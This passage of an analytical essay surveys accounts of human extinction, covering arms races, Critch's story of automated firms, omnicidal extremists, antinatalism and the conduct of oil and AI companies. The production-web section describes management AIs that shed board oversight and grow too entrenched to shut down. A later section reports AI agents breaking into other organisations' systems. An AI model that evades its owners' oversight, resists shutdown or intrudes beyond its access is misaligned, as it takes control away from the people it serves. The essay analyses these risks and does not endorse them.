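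In Thompson's account, each side's new weapons gave the other a reason to build more. Laboratories, factories and armed forces came to depend on the work, and governments found a permanent crisis useful for silencing critics. Thompson reports that one motive for Chevaline, a British nuclear weapons programme costing £1,000 million, was to give the scientists at Aldermaston something to do. He thought the Cold War had begun for reasons historians would one day be able to explain, but that it now kept itself going.

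Thompson expected the superpowers to collide within two decades, which he said would end northern civilisation but not all life. This would be a terrible collapse, though not human extinction. He imagined plague, famine and fortified farms in the north, while economies in Australia, Argentina and South Africa might survive almost undamaged.

Mike Davis, an American Marxist, replied to Thompson in *Nuclear Imperialism and Extended Deterrence*, admiring his call to action but questioning his pessimism. He thought the arms race still served a purpose, because American nuclear weapons discouraged the Soviet Union from interfering when the United States used force in poorer countries. If so, the weapons were tools of a policy, and a different policy could reduce their number.

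The collision never came. In 1987 the superpowers agreed to scrap the medium-range missiles that had alarmed Thompson, and the number of nuclear warheads worldwide has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000. A sociologist writing on the blog Sociological Eye (2020) calls Mills's analysis realistic and asks how he could still have been wrong. According to *The Causes of World War III: Thirty years later*, an article in *Sociological Forum*, Mills exaggerated the power of the military and the weakness of civilian groups. Thompson's defenders can answer that protest and diplomacy were the resistance he had called for. Even so, the push towards extinction was weaker than he feared, since governments could reverse it within ten years.

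### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how competition between automated companies might lead to extinction. He starts with a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still gets there. This is an example of a "robust agent-agnostic process", which tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step.

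Critch's main example is a story about companies:

1. Software firms start selling an AI assistant that recommends business decisions. Managers discover that it can run their staff directly, and companies that don't use it fall behind.
2. The most automated companies in mining, construction, utilities and similar industries trade mainly with one another, because they can make deals faster that way. With robotic factories they no longer need anything from outside this "production web".
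3. One of them builds an AI engineer, which improves the management software. Within a few years nearly all the human staff have left, with generous payments.
4. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and governments lose the records they would need to audit them. Consumers are getting cheap goods, so lawyers cannot show the harm that competition law requires.
5. By the time people are certain that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, the factories are too well defended, and too necessary to daily life, for anyone to shut them down.
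6. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

Critch then changes the details, but the ending stays the same. In one version, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In another, banks automate too and regulators demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. Critch compares competitive pressure to a control loop, such as a thermostat, which corrects departures from a set course. If one firm refuses to automate, another takes its customers.

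This process has no mind, but it comes close to having an aim, because when one route is blocked it reaches the same outcome by another. But that outcome is faster production, not extinction. In every version, people lose their jobs because they are slower than machines, and they die because the machines' industries ruin the land, water and air. If a few thousand people survived in a sealed shelter that no company wanted, nothing in the story would make a company hunt them down. Extinction is still a side effect, though of a process much harder to stop than a single reckless firm.

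In the discussion under the post, critics asked when a company that really served its shareholders would start to act against them. Shareholders need to breathe, so if oxygen were running out, a company working for them would put as much effort into securing it as into building factories, and would have warned its board long before. An economy that invests nearly everything can still spend the proceeds on what its owners want.

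The critics also doubted that looking after people would cost enough to matter. Suppose growth is proportional to saving, and one owner saves 95 per cent of her income while everyone else saves 99 per cent. When the economy has grown 10,000-fold, she still has about 69 per cent of her original share and is vastly richer than when she began. Governments could also intervene during that growth, and they already regulate companies for reasons much less important than human survival.

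Critch replied that the company's owners would allow it to drift away from them. At first, the software acting as chief executive checks its decisions with the board. Rival companies drop such checks to save time, so the board does too, even after the software warns that its decisions will suit the board less well. Every board agrees to each step while wishing that all the others would stop. The critics think that software does not do what its owners want if it keeps them happy from day to day while leading them to their deaths.

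I think the critics are only partly right. They show that competition does not kill anyone in the story unless the machines also fail their owners, but competition can explain why the owners would rely on the machines before they were ready. Another reader, who praised the post highly, pointed out that it assumes businesses always make the most efficient change, although large firms can remain inefficient for a long time and customers can rebel. Critch himself put the chance of extinction this century through competing cultures gradually surrendering control at 10 per cent or more, which is a very high risk but far from making extinction the default outcome.

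### An economy that people served once before

The economist John Gowdy argues in *Ultrasocial* (2021) that competition between societies trapped people in an economy that did not serve them. When people took up grain farming around 10,000 years ago, they began to live rather like ants and termites, in large groups with a detailed division of labour and a store of surplus food. Groups with a bigger surplus grew and displaced their neighbours. Gowdy calls these societies superorganisms because they expanded whether or not this was good for the individuals in them. Many early farmers were shorter and less healthy than the foragers before them. He sees the global market economy as a continuation of this process and blames it for climate change and the loss of other species.

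Farming spread although no one chose it for humanity as a whole, but it led to population growth rather than extinction, from a few million people to about eight billion. Farming societies needed people to work the fields and fight the neighbours in order to expand. Gowdy's history therefore supports the claim that competition can make lives worse. It would support the claim about extinction only if economies could grow without human labour, as they do in Critch's story.

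### The Lethal Reality Hypothesis

*The Lethal Reality Hypothesis* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the most general version of the argument, in which extinction is the default for any civilisation, including one that never invents AI or nuclear weapons. Its author says the full hypothesis could easily be wrong but thinks it likely enough to take seriously.

On this view, the goals of people, companies and governments do not depend closely on whether civilisation survives. Feedback might correct this, as pain makes a person take her hand off a hot stove. To work against extinction, a warning would have to come early enough, be painful enough that people accept the burden of a remedy, and reflect the size of the danger. The argument is that most threats to a whole civilisation probably do not give such warnings.

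Leaders who spend money on survival can also lose power to rivals who don't. The author imagines that Cthulhu, H. P. Lovecraft's fictional monster, is asleep in the Pacific and will destroy humanity in about 200 years. Everyone accepts the evidence, and a joint defence is affordable, but the author still predicts failure. A leader who pays for the defence has less to spend on growth, weapons or popular programmes than a rival who only gives speeches about the threat. The rival gains power, and the defence loses its supporters. The author calls this "extinctive pressure" and compares working against it to sailing against the wind, which is possible but slow, and so a disadvantage in a race.

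Competition can favour preparation if disasters are frequent and mild. Animals have immune systems because infections were common, and animals with better defences survived more of them. But a disaster that kills everyone leaves no better-prepared group to take over. People may learn useful habits from smaller disasters, but these habits might not work against a new kind of danger.

The author identifies the best counterargument as instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to stay alive, since a dead agent cannot pursue its goals. If people and institutions acted on that reason well enough and soon enough, the hypothesis would be false. The author expects them to act too late, because a species builds a civilisation as soon as it is just clever enough to do so, and anyone who then understands the danger still has to compete with equally clever people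 who devote no resources to avoiding it.

The first long reply under the essay objects that the essay assumes nearly perfect competition. Bacteria may live like that, but people also have laws, alliances and governments, and the Montreal Protocol shows that they can act together against a slow global danger. The commenter also finds it odd to assume both unrestrained competition and weapons that can destroy the world. If countries regularly attacked one another with nuclear and biological weapons, countries without bunkers and medical defences would lose, so competition would favour preparing for disaster.

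Its other main objection is that goals can be unrelated without conflicting. Suppose a government has 1,000 possible plans, and a plan's effect on survival can't be predicted from its effect on growth. About 10 of the 100 best plans for growth will also be among the 100 best for survival. A government that cared only slightly about survival could choose one of those 10 and give up very little growth. The chemical plant manager had only 10 units of effort to divide between output and safety, so any effort spent on safety was taken from output. Real governments are somewhere between these cases. Clean water makes workers healthier and reduces epidemics, while a stockpile of vaccine against a disease that may never appear is mostly a cost.

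The essay's author found much of this plausible but disagreed on two points. Even if most threats give good warnings, a few that don't could be enough to end humanity. And although a plan that serves both goals may exist, the author saw no reason why competitors would look for it. Another commenter argued that tribes and nations that neglect their own survival die out, which should favour more careful ones. A third answered that there are too few societies for this to have much effect. Biologists have a similar dispute about whether selection can preserve a population whose members gain by harming it.

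### Whether small risks must add up

Small risks add up over centuries just as they do over repeated races, and any constant risk of extinction, however low, eventually makes extinction almost certain. The essay gives the example of a 1 per cent risk per century. The chance of surviving n centuries is then 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90 per cent over 1,000 years, 37 per cent over 10,000 years and 0.004 per cent over 100,000 years.

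The result is very different if the risk falls:

| Risk of extinction per century | Chance of surviving 10,000 years | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 37% | 0% |
| 1% at first, halving every 1,000 years | 82% | 82% |
| 1% at first, halving every century | 98% | 98% |

In the last case the risks are 1 per cent, 0.5 per cent, 0.25 per cent and so on. However many we add, the total stays below 2 per cent, so the chance that extinction ever happens is at most 2 per cent. In general, a civilisation has some chance of lasting for ever if the risks for all future centuries add up to a finite number and no single century is certain to be fatal.

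Slower progress can still give humanity an enormous amount of time. If the risk were 1 per cent in the first century, 1/2 per cent in the second, 1/3 per cent in the third and so on, the total would grow without limit, so extinction would eventually be certain. But the total would grow so slowly that humanity would have about an 87 per cent chance of surviving for a million centuries.

The essay adds that progress on average does not protect a civilisation from bad luck. Suppose its prospects improve by 50 per cent or worsen by 40 per cent each century, with equal probability. The average over many such civilisations rises by 5 per cent a century. But a civilisation with equal numbers of good and bad centuries loses 10 per cent every two centuries, because 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Rare but extreme shocks make this decline worse. The author admits that, taken literally, the argument implies that every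 organism and species is doomed, and concludes only that survival requires a strong way of correcting damage.

So the compounding argument cannot establish that extinction is the default, because it assumes that the risk stays constant, and the two sides disagree about whether the risk can fall. The long reply to the essay suggests that a richer civilisation could spend more on safety, and that one with no dangerous inventions left to make might face little risk. The essay's author answers that competition will keep cutting the share people spend on safety, and that more people will be able to destroy everything as technology improves.

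### One decision-maker for the world

If competition always defeated restraint, the obvious remedy would be to end competition at the top. Bostrom (2004) examines this possibility in *The Future of Human Evolution*. He imagines that people can copy their minds into computers. Some of these minds save effort by outsourcing their arithmetic, then their language and finally their decisions to specialised programs. The efficient minds multiply and the rest fall behind, and the eventual result may be a rich and complicated society in which nobody is conscious. In a milder version, the workers remain conscious but have no time for love, play or art.

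Bostrom does not claim that either future is likely, and says there is no strong reason to expect evolution in that direction or to rule it out. His concern is wider than human extinction, because he also counts it as a disaster if beings of the kind we value survive but control a shrinking share of the world's resources.

He considers two ways of preventing such a future. One is to stop the ruthlessly efficient types from appearing, but he thinks this would require a society with almost no change, and some people alive today would already choose to become such types. The other is to change which types succeed, for instance by taxing the minds that outsource everything and subsidising those that do not. A country that did this alone would become less productive than its rivals and lose ground to them, because selection would still act between countries.

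Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control such selection over the long run. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers, an extremely capable machine, or a self-enforcing moral code. Since it would have no outside competitors to overtake it, it could adopt policies that reduced its output.

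The conclusion depends on how quickly careful countries fall behind. If restraint reduces their growth by only a few per cent, they may have a long time to negotiate. Governments can also agree to limit one danger without giving up control of every other decision. Bostrom expects much less time in a world where minds can be copied, because their numbers could double in days.

Bostrom warns that a singleton could increase the risk of an oppressive regime that is both global and permanent. No foreign country would be left to shelter refugees, support opponents or show that another policy worked better. A bad decision would apply everywhere at once. And if a world authority had a constant chance, however small, of turning into a tyranny that nobody could remove, it would eventually become one.

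## The view that some people do want extinction

The side-effect view and the competition view both assume that hardly anyone wants humanity to end. But even if only one person in ten million wanted everyone dead, there would be about 800 such people in the world. On a third view, these people are a danger in their own right, because technology might one day allow just one of them to act on that wish.

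### The apocalyptic residual

Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. He argues that human character varies so much that some small fraction of people would choose any act, however reckless or self-defeating, out of ideological hatred, revenge, greed, delusion or a wish to see what would happen. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would commit an act of mass destruction whatever the penalty, even if they were certain to be caught.

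Most of the motives on Bostrom's list do not require extinction. An extortionist needs someone alive to pay him, and people who want revenge usually want it on particular enemies. The people who want every human dead must therefore be fewer than the people with any motive on the list, possibly far fewer.

The philosopher Émile Torres argues in *Agential Risks* (2016) that anyone who would cause human extinction on purpose must be willing to die and must want everyone else to die too. This rules out most violent organisations. Torres points out in *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) that the Irish Republican Army could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity, and that North Korea's rulers need a country to rule. Suicide bombers are willing to die, but they normally expect their side to benefit.

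Torres lists five kinds of agent that might bring about an existential catastrophe: superintelligent machines, individuals with private grievances, ecoterrorists, religious terrorists and rogue states. States are unlikely to want extinction, and a machine would be more likely to cause it as a side effect, which leaves three kinds of people who might want it. Torres suspects that individuals with grievances are the most numerous. Torres gives the example of Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold, who murdered twelve students and a teacher at Columbine High School in 1999 and then killed themselves, and thinks they would have pressed a button that killed everyone. This is a guess, since people who hate their school may not hate the whole world.

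Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, later sorted the same people by four goals: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, setting off an apocalyptic war, and causing extinction. Only the last is omnicide, and the best-known cases involve the other three. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, killed three Americans with home-made bombs because he wanted to end industrial society, but he expected people to go on living without it.

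### Aum Shinrikyo and RISE

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, is the usual example of a group that tried to end the world. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that his followers had to start the coming apocalypse, from which he would emerge as a new Christ. According to *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023), the group turned to violence after failing to win seats in the Japanese parliament. It sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a device for causing earthquakes. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing thirteen people and injuring thousands.

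Aum did not aim at extinction and lacked the means to cause it. It taught that a third world war would spare people with good karma and those under its own protection, so a war that also killed its followers would have counted as a failure. The immediate purpose of the subway attack was to disrupt police raids that the leaders expected within days. The group had plenty of money and trained scientists, but its attempted biological attacks made nobody ill.

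RISE, a small group in Chicago in the early 1970s, came closer to seeking extinction. According to Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat*, its members wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth themselves, though such motives are "by no means common among terrorists". Police broke up the plot in 1972 before it had hurt anyone. Kallenborn and Ackerman observe that a group that means to repopulate the planet has to avoid any method that would leave it uninhabitable.

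Unlike Aum and RISE, some groups have been willing to die themselves. In 1997, 39 members of the American sect Heaven's Gate killed themselves, believing they would board a spacecraft, but they attacked nobody else. Torres, writing in 2016, knew of no notable group that had been willing to die and had also wanted everyone to die.

### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025 a car bomb exploded outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. It killed Guy Edward Bartkus, the 25-year-old who had built it, and slightly injured four other people. The FBI treated the attack as terrorism and attributed it to a "nihilistic" ideology, according to an early report in Greek, ekriti.gr's *Επίθεση σε κλινική στην Καλιφόρνια*. Investigators were still looking for a statement when the report was published.

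Bartkus explained his views in a recording and on a website. He called himself a "pro-mortalist", meaning he believed that death is better than life and should come sooner rather than later. He complained that he had been born without his consent, and he looked forward to "sterilizing this planet of the disease of life".

This wish went beyond human extinction, and unlike Asahara he did not exempt himself. But the bombing was not a plan for achieving it, because damaging one clinic could not lead to a lifeless planet. Even the clinic's stored embryos survived. The attack makes more sense as a protest, or as revenge for having been born. The case still shows that a person can hold the most extreme of these views sincerely enough to die for it, though he had no means of bringing about what he wanted.

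### Preferring that humanity end

News reports on Bartkus often mentioned antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to have children. Its best-known defender is the South African philosopher David Benatar, who argues in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that coming into existence is always a harm. In his view, pain is bad and pleasure is good for people who exist. If a person never exists, the absence of their pain is good, but the absence of their pleasure is not bad, because nobody is deprived of it. He concludes that never existing has an advantage over existing and no drawback.

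Benatar accepts that humanity would die out if everyone took his advice, and he thinks this would be better than continuing. But he defends extinction only through people dying without being replaced, not through killing. Someone who already exists usually has an interest in staying alive, which killing would violate. He also allows that having a few more children might be justified if this spared the last generation some suffering.

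The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement reaches a similar conclusion for the sake of other species. Its motto is "May we live long and die out", and it rejects coercion. Its supporters do aim at extinction by the working definition, since they want it for its own sake or for nature's and would presumably try a new argument if the old one failed. The aim is harmless because they will pursue it only by voluntary means, and these would require almost everyone to agree. If 99 per cent of people stopped having children, the remaining 80 million could still continue the species.

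Approval of killing is much rarer. The Gaia Liberation Front, an obscure group known mainly for a 1990s manifesto, calls humans an alien species and urges their extermination. Philosophers also discuss strong negative utilitarianism, which holds that only reducing suffering matters. In 1958 R. N. Smart pointed out that it seems to require a "benevolent world-exploder" who would painlessly kill everyone. He meant this as an objection to the theory. Kallenborn and Ackerman had found no violent group that adopted the theory as its platform, but Bartkus's writings come close to it.

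### Welcoming replacement by AI

Other people expect machines to succeed humanity and don't mind. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on machine learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans was "inevitable". He argued that no authority speaks for all of humanity, that researchers will discover how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will eventually gain resources and power. He suggested that people could think of such machines as their offspring and be proud of them.

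Daniel Faggella, an American entrepreneur, held a gathering in San Francisco in June 2025 on the idea of a "worthy successor". He defines this as an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would "gladly prefer that it (not humanity) determine the future path of life itself". He has called for international coordination because he fears that a race between developers would produce an unworthy successor.

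Neither Sutton nor Faggella meets the tests for aiming at extinction. Sutton thinks succession will happen anyway, so he has no need to plan it, and because he counts augmented humans among the possible successors, his prediction could come true without anybody dying. If people and machines lived side by side for a million years, neither man would have a reason to kill off the people. They want a certain kind of intelligence to exist, and they accept that humans may not last. The philosopher Derek Shiller comes closer to recommending extinction. In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), he argued that if people could create artificial beings with much better lives, they should engineer their own extinction to make room for them. This is only an argument in a journal, though, and it depends on an ability nobody has yet.

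People who accept human extinction without pursuing it can still add to the risk. In the example of two rivals racing to develop a technology, each would work carefully only if it stood to lose more than nine times the value of the prize. A developer who thinks a world of machines would be fine has less to lose from human extinction, so he would take a greater chance of it than his rivals would.

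### What surveys can show

Some surveys seem to show that very many people have destructive wishes. The political scientists Michael Bang Petersen, Mathias Osmundsen and Kevin Arceneaux developed a questionnaire to measure what they call the "need for chaos", and used it in eight studies of Americans published in 2023. Respondents rate how far they agree with statements such as "I think society should be burned to the ground" and "Sometimes I just feel like destroying beautiful things". In an earlier version of the research, about a quarter of the American respondents agreed with the first statement.

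The item closest to omnicide describes fantasising about a natural disaster that wipes out most of humanity so that a small group can start again. Aum and RISE also imagined survivors and a new beginning, but this fantasy does not require the respondent to do anything. A related 2021 study of representative samples in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States found that some people with a high need for chaos wanted to rebuild society, while others seemed to enjoy destruction for its own sake.

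Agreement with such statements is a poor guide to action. A quarter of American adults is more than 60 million people, and hardly any of them have committed arson. The researchers set out to explain why people share hostile political rumours online, which takes almost no effort. Some respondents also answer carelessly or as a joke. In an online opt-in survey by the Pew Research Center, 12 per cent of respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

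A more basic problem is that people who want extinction may be too rare for surveys to find. If one person in ten million truly wanted everyone dead, researchers would have to question about ten million people to expect to find one, and that person might well lie. Any figure for how many such people exist is therefore an assumption.

### What terrorists could do

Kallenborn and Ackerman, who study terrorism and unconventional weapons, accept that at least a handful of individuals almost certainly want to exterminate humanity. They take comfort from two things: a lone person would find it much harder than a group would, and members of a group usually have to share a motive. Personal despair can make one person want the world to end, but recruiting a team of skilled colleagues requires an ideology. They find only three plausible ones: the belief that a corrupt world must perish to make way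 for a better one, extreme environmentalism, and strong negative utilitarianism.

They describe three ways in which terrorists might cause extinction or a global collapse. The most obvious is to attack directly or try to provoke a nuclear war between states. This would take extraordinary skill, more than even a typical state-backed group has, and provoking a war also depends on leaders reacting as the terrorists hope. Terrorists might instead sabotage a defence against some other danger. For example, if a large asteroid were approaching, a sympathiser inside the space agency could help to kill everyone by delaying the mission to deflect it. This would take only modest skill, but the opportunity might not arise for centuries.

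In the remaining case, extinction would be a side effect of terrorism. A group with limited political goals might attack with a modified germ, and governments might respond by restricting biological research so severely that nobody could develop a vaccine against the next natural pandemic. The attackers would have wanted neither the restrictions nor the pandemic.

Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that the likelihood of terrorists causing such harm is "extremely low", at least in the near to medium term. They acknowledge that they base this judgement on a handful of failed attempts. They expect biotechnology and AI to lower the barriers, possibly by a great deal, so their estimate will need revising as these technologies advance.

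### Motive and means

The danger depends on how many people have both the motive and the means. Suppose one person in ten million has the motive and one million people have the means. If the two are independent, the expected number with both is 1,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.1. If the means spread to 100 million people, the expected number rises to 10, even though the motive is no more common.

The chance that at least one such person exists is 1 − e⁻ⁿ, where n is the expected number of such people. The last column shows how that chance changes if the motive becomes half as common.

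| People with the means | Expected number who also have the motive | Chance of at least one | Chance if half as many have the motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% | 39% |
| 100 million | 10 | over 99.9% | 99.3% |

These are the chances that such a person exists. They might still never try, or might try and fail, as Aum did with far more help than most people could find.

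The weakest assumption is that means and motive are independent. Dangerous skills usually take years of training among colleagues, and a person in deep despair or hostile to society is less likely to complete it. If people with the means were ten times less likely than average to have the motive, all the expected numbers would fall tenfold. But motive can also make people more likely to have the means, because a determined person may seek out the training, and Aum deliberately recruited scientists. Torres cites a description of the typical member of one radical environmental group as well educated and good with technology.

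The means that someone would need to attempt extinction spread for ordinary reasons. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe cheaper laboratory equipment, online courses and a competition in which student teams engineer organisms at a level that only advanced laboratories could reach a few years earlier. The people responsible want to cure diseases, teach students or sell equipment. Their work determines how much a malicious person can do, so any rise in the risk of deliberate extinction is a side effect of it. This view therefore partly depends on the side-effect view.

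### Fewer people with the motive, or fewer with the means

Bostrom doubts that reducing the number of people who want destruction would help much once a dangerous technology is easy to use. He estimates that halving this "apocalyptic residual" might cut this kind of risk to civilisation by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many destroyers it would take. Suppose a million people would use some weapon, and the number needed to ruin civilisation could be anything from one to a million, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the million helps only if the number needed is between 500,000 and a million, and the chance of that is about 5 per cent.

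In the early years of a technology, when only a million people have the means, the table shows that halving the share of people with the motive nearly halves the chance that anyone has both. Once 100 million people have the means, halving that share makes almost no difference. Bostrom similarly thinks that screening applicants to certain laboratories could help for the first few years after a dangerous discovery.

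The Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković puts more emphasis on changing motives. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he argues that the apocalyptic residual has no fixed membership, so the useful question is what turns people into members. His answer is totalitarianism, which he thinks breeds nihilism in its followers and hatred of humanity in some of its victims. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. He proposes resisting totalitarian movements and deradicalising the people they have damaged.

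A novel is weak evidence that resisting totalitarianism would reduce the residual of people who want extinction, though resisting it is worthwhile for other reasons. Aum, RISE and Bartkus all came from democracies. Aum controlled its members tightly enough to count as totalitarian in Ćirković's broad sense, but Bartkus is not known to have been under any similar control. Even in the novel, the astrophysicist's chief ally is an American billionaire with an ecological motive.

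Ćirković's warning about surveillance is more convincing. Bostrom considers what it would take to stop every would-be destroyer, and imagines a world where everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software scans for suspicious behaviour, and officials review whatever it flags. Ćirković fears that such a system could drift towards totalitarianism and so create more of the people it was meant to catch. It would also make many mistakes. If 800 people wanted to kill everyone, and the software identified 99 per cent of them while wrongly flagging only one innocent person in a thousand, it would flag about eight million innocent people, and only about one suspect in 10,000 would be one of the 800.

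Kallenborn and Ackerman suggest a narrower approach: having a few intelligence or police officers specialise in groups that want a global catastrophe. These officers would also watch apocalyptic movements that have never been violent, which Kallenborn and Ackerman admit would be hard to reconcile with freedom of religion and speech. This approach might have worked against Aum, which had thousands of members and bought equipment on a large scale, but it would be much less useful against someone like Bartkus, who had no criminal record.

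Restricting access to the means of destruction does not require knowing who wants extinction, and it also protects against accidents. Torres imagines 500 people who each have a button that would destroy the world and a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing it by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that somebody presses one within ten years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent, even if none of the 500 wants extinction. One of Bostrom's more modest proposals is that a few closely monitored companies should make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines.

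## The view that a few powerful groups knowingly impose the risk

Almost nobody who wants human extinction has the means to cause it. Governments, armed forces and very large companies come closest to having the means, and relatively few people run them. Luke Kemp, who studies the collapse of societies at the University of Cambridge, thinks these organisations are the main source of catastrophic risk. They don't want extinction, but he thinks they know that their work endangers other people and carry on because they benefit from it.

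### Agents of doom

Kemp set out this view in "Agents of Doom", a 2021 essay for the BBC. CSER, the research centre where he works, quotes the essay's claim that nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies all come from "secretive, unchecked, power". His book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) extends the argument to more than 400 societies that collapsed over the past 5,000 years. Penguin Random House describes the "Goliaths" of the title as large societies built on hierarchies, which look strong but keep falling apart.

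Kemp blames particular groups rather than human nature. *Self-termination is most likely* (Carrington, 2025), a *Guardian* interview, quotes him as pessimistic about the future but "optimistic about people". In a longer extract in the Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, he names the groups he holds responsible: "the military-industrial complex, big tech and the fossil fuel industry".

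On this view, calling extinction a side effect makes a decision to risk it sound like an accident. Strategic Bomber does not aim at the children's deaths, but he chose a plan that he knew would kill them. Kemp would add that the people who choose such plans usually keep the gains and leave most of the danger to others. *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* (Kemp, 2023) calls the ecological crisis a matter of "public risks and private benefits".

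His chapter supports this with figures on who causes climate change. Ten countries account for over 75 per cent of all past emissions. Between 1990 and 2015, the richest 1 per cent of people produced 15 per cent of emissions, and the richest 10 per cent produced 52 per cent. These figures show that responsibility is unequal, but not that a small group bears it, because the groups they describe are large. The ten countries include the United States, China and India, which together have more than three billion inhabitants. The richest tenth of humanity in those years was over 600 million people, including much of the middle class of Europe and North America.

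Kemp's evidence also concerns catastrophe more than extinction. All the collapses in his book left survivors. He writes that nobody knows whether ecological breakdown could spiral into human extinction, and he doubts that any single hazard would cause it directly. His better evidence is about particular companies that knew of a danger and worked to stop anyone from limiting it.

### What Exxon knew

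In July 1977 James Black, a scientist at the oil company Exxon, warned its management committee that carbon dioxide could make the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. Exxon then built its own climate models. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) checked how accurate the company's forecasts had been.

They found 16 temperature forecasts from 1977 to 2003 in 32 internal documents and 72 scientific articles by company scientists. They then compared each forecast with the warming that followed, up to 2019 in most cases. Ten of the 16 forecasts (63 per cent) matched that warming within the statistical uncertainty. Some graphs contained several forecasts for different levels of carbon dioxide. If each graph or table counts only once, ten out of 12 matched (83 per cent). The company's forecasts averaged 0.20°C of warming per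 decade, give or take 0.04°C, and 18 academic and government models from about the same period averaged 0.19°C.

Supran and colleagues also gave each forecast a skill score, which compares its error with the error of assuming that temperatures will not change. For example, if that assumption is wrong by 0.6°C and the forecast by 0.2°C, the score is 1 − 0.2/0.6, or 67 per cent. The company's forecasts averaged 67 per cent, while those that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 per cent.

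The company said something different in public. An internal memo of 1988 proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. In 2000 Lee Raymond, chief executive of what had become ExxonMobil, wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough to make reasonable predictions. His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, although Exxon's 1982 forecast had put the difference in warming at 1.3°C.

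Two of the study's three authors disclose that they have given expert help in lawsuits against oil companies, and the Rockefeller Family Fund, which partly funded the study, has publicly condemned ExxonMobil. The company denies misleading anyone, and in 2019 it won a case in which New York's attorney general accused it of deceiving investors about the costs of climate regulation. But the forecasts are documented, and anyone can compare them with the temperature record. Five of the 12 documents containing them were published articles, so the company concealed less about the climate than Kemp's word "secretive" suggests. Outsiders could not see, however, how clearly its scientists had briefed its managers.

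Exxon did not aim at global warming, since it would have been just as willing to sell oil that didn't warm the climate. But according to Kemp, it used an industry association from the 1980s onwards to coordinate efforts to discredit the science and block international climate policy. So an unintended harm can persist because somebody intentionally prevents its correction. In Boorse's example, the leaking hose also disabled the person who would have mended it, but that was an accident.

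### What the heads of AI companies have said

Unlike Exxon, the heads of AI companies have mostly warned the public of the danger themselves. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Ten months later he helped found OpenAI, which set out to build that kind of intelligence.

In May 2023 Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research charity. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war (quoted in full in *TASRA*, Critch and Russell 2023). In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter asking developers to pause work on the most powerful systems for six months. He announced his own AI company, xAI, that July, and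 in 2024 he put the chance that AI would end humanity at about 10 or 20 per cent.

Others have given higher figures. Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Emad Mostaque, the former head of Stability AI, puts the chance of doom at 50 per cent in Shapira's interview *Emad Mostaque Has A 50% P(Doom) & A Plan To Lower It*. He has started another AI company that he hopes will reduce that chance.

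The warnings became more urgent in September 2026, after AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Stanzl reports in *Will die KI wirklich die Weltherrschaft?* that a researcher left Anthropic, warning that humanity was heading for its own extinction. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI then called for slower development, and some companies had already paused parts of their work. Amodei described the risks as grave and included losing control of AI systems among them.

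None of this proves that the danger is real. Andreas Kugi, an engineering professor in Vienna whom Stanzl interviewed, sees no evidence that an all-capable superintelligence will emerge, and he expects shortages of data, computing power and energy to limit progress. Some critics suspect the companies' motives. *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (Stoller, 2026) argues that the more immediate danger is letting the people who build AI decide how governments control it.

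The statements are better evidence about the executives than about the technology. If the executives don't believe their own warnings, they have misled the public, but they are not knowingly risking its extinction. If they do believe them, they are doing what Kemp describes, but openly. Being open about a danger gives people a chance to object, which Exxon's customers largely lacked, but it isn't the same as getting their consent.

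### Whether stopping would change anything

The usual reply is that another firm will replace any firm that stops, as in the competitive trap and Critch's production web. Kemp's critics can say he has mistaken the current holders of certain jobs for the cause of the problem.

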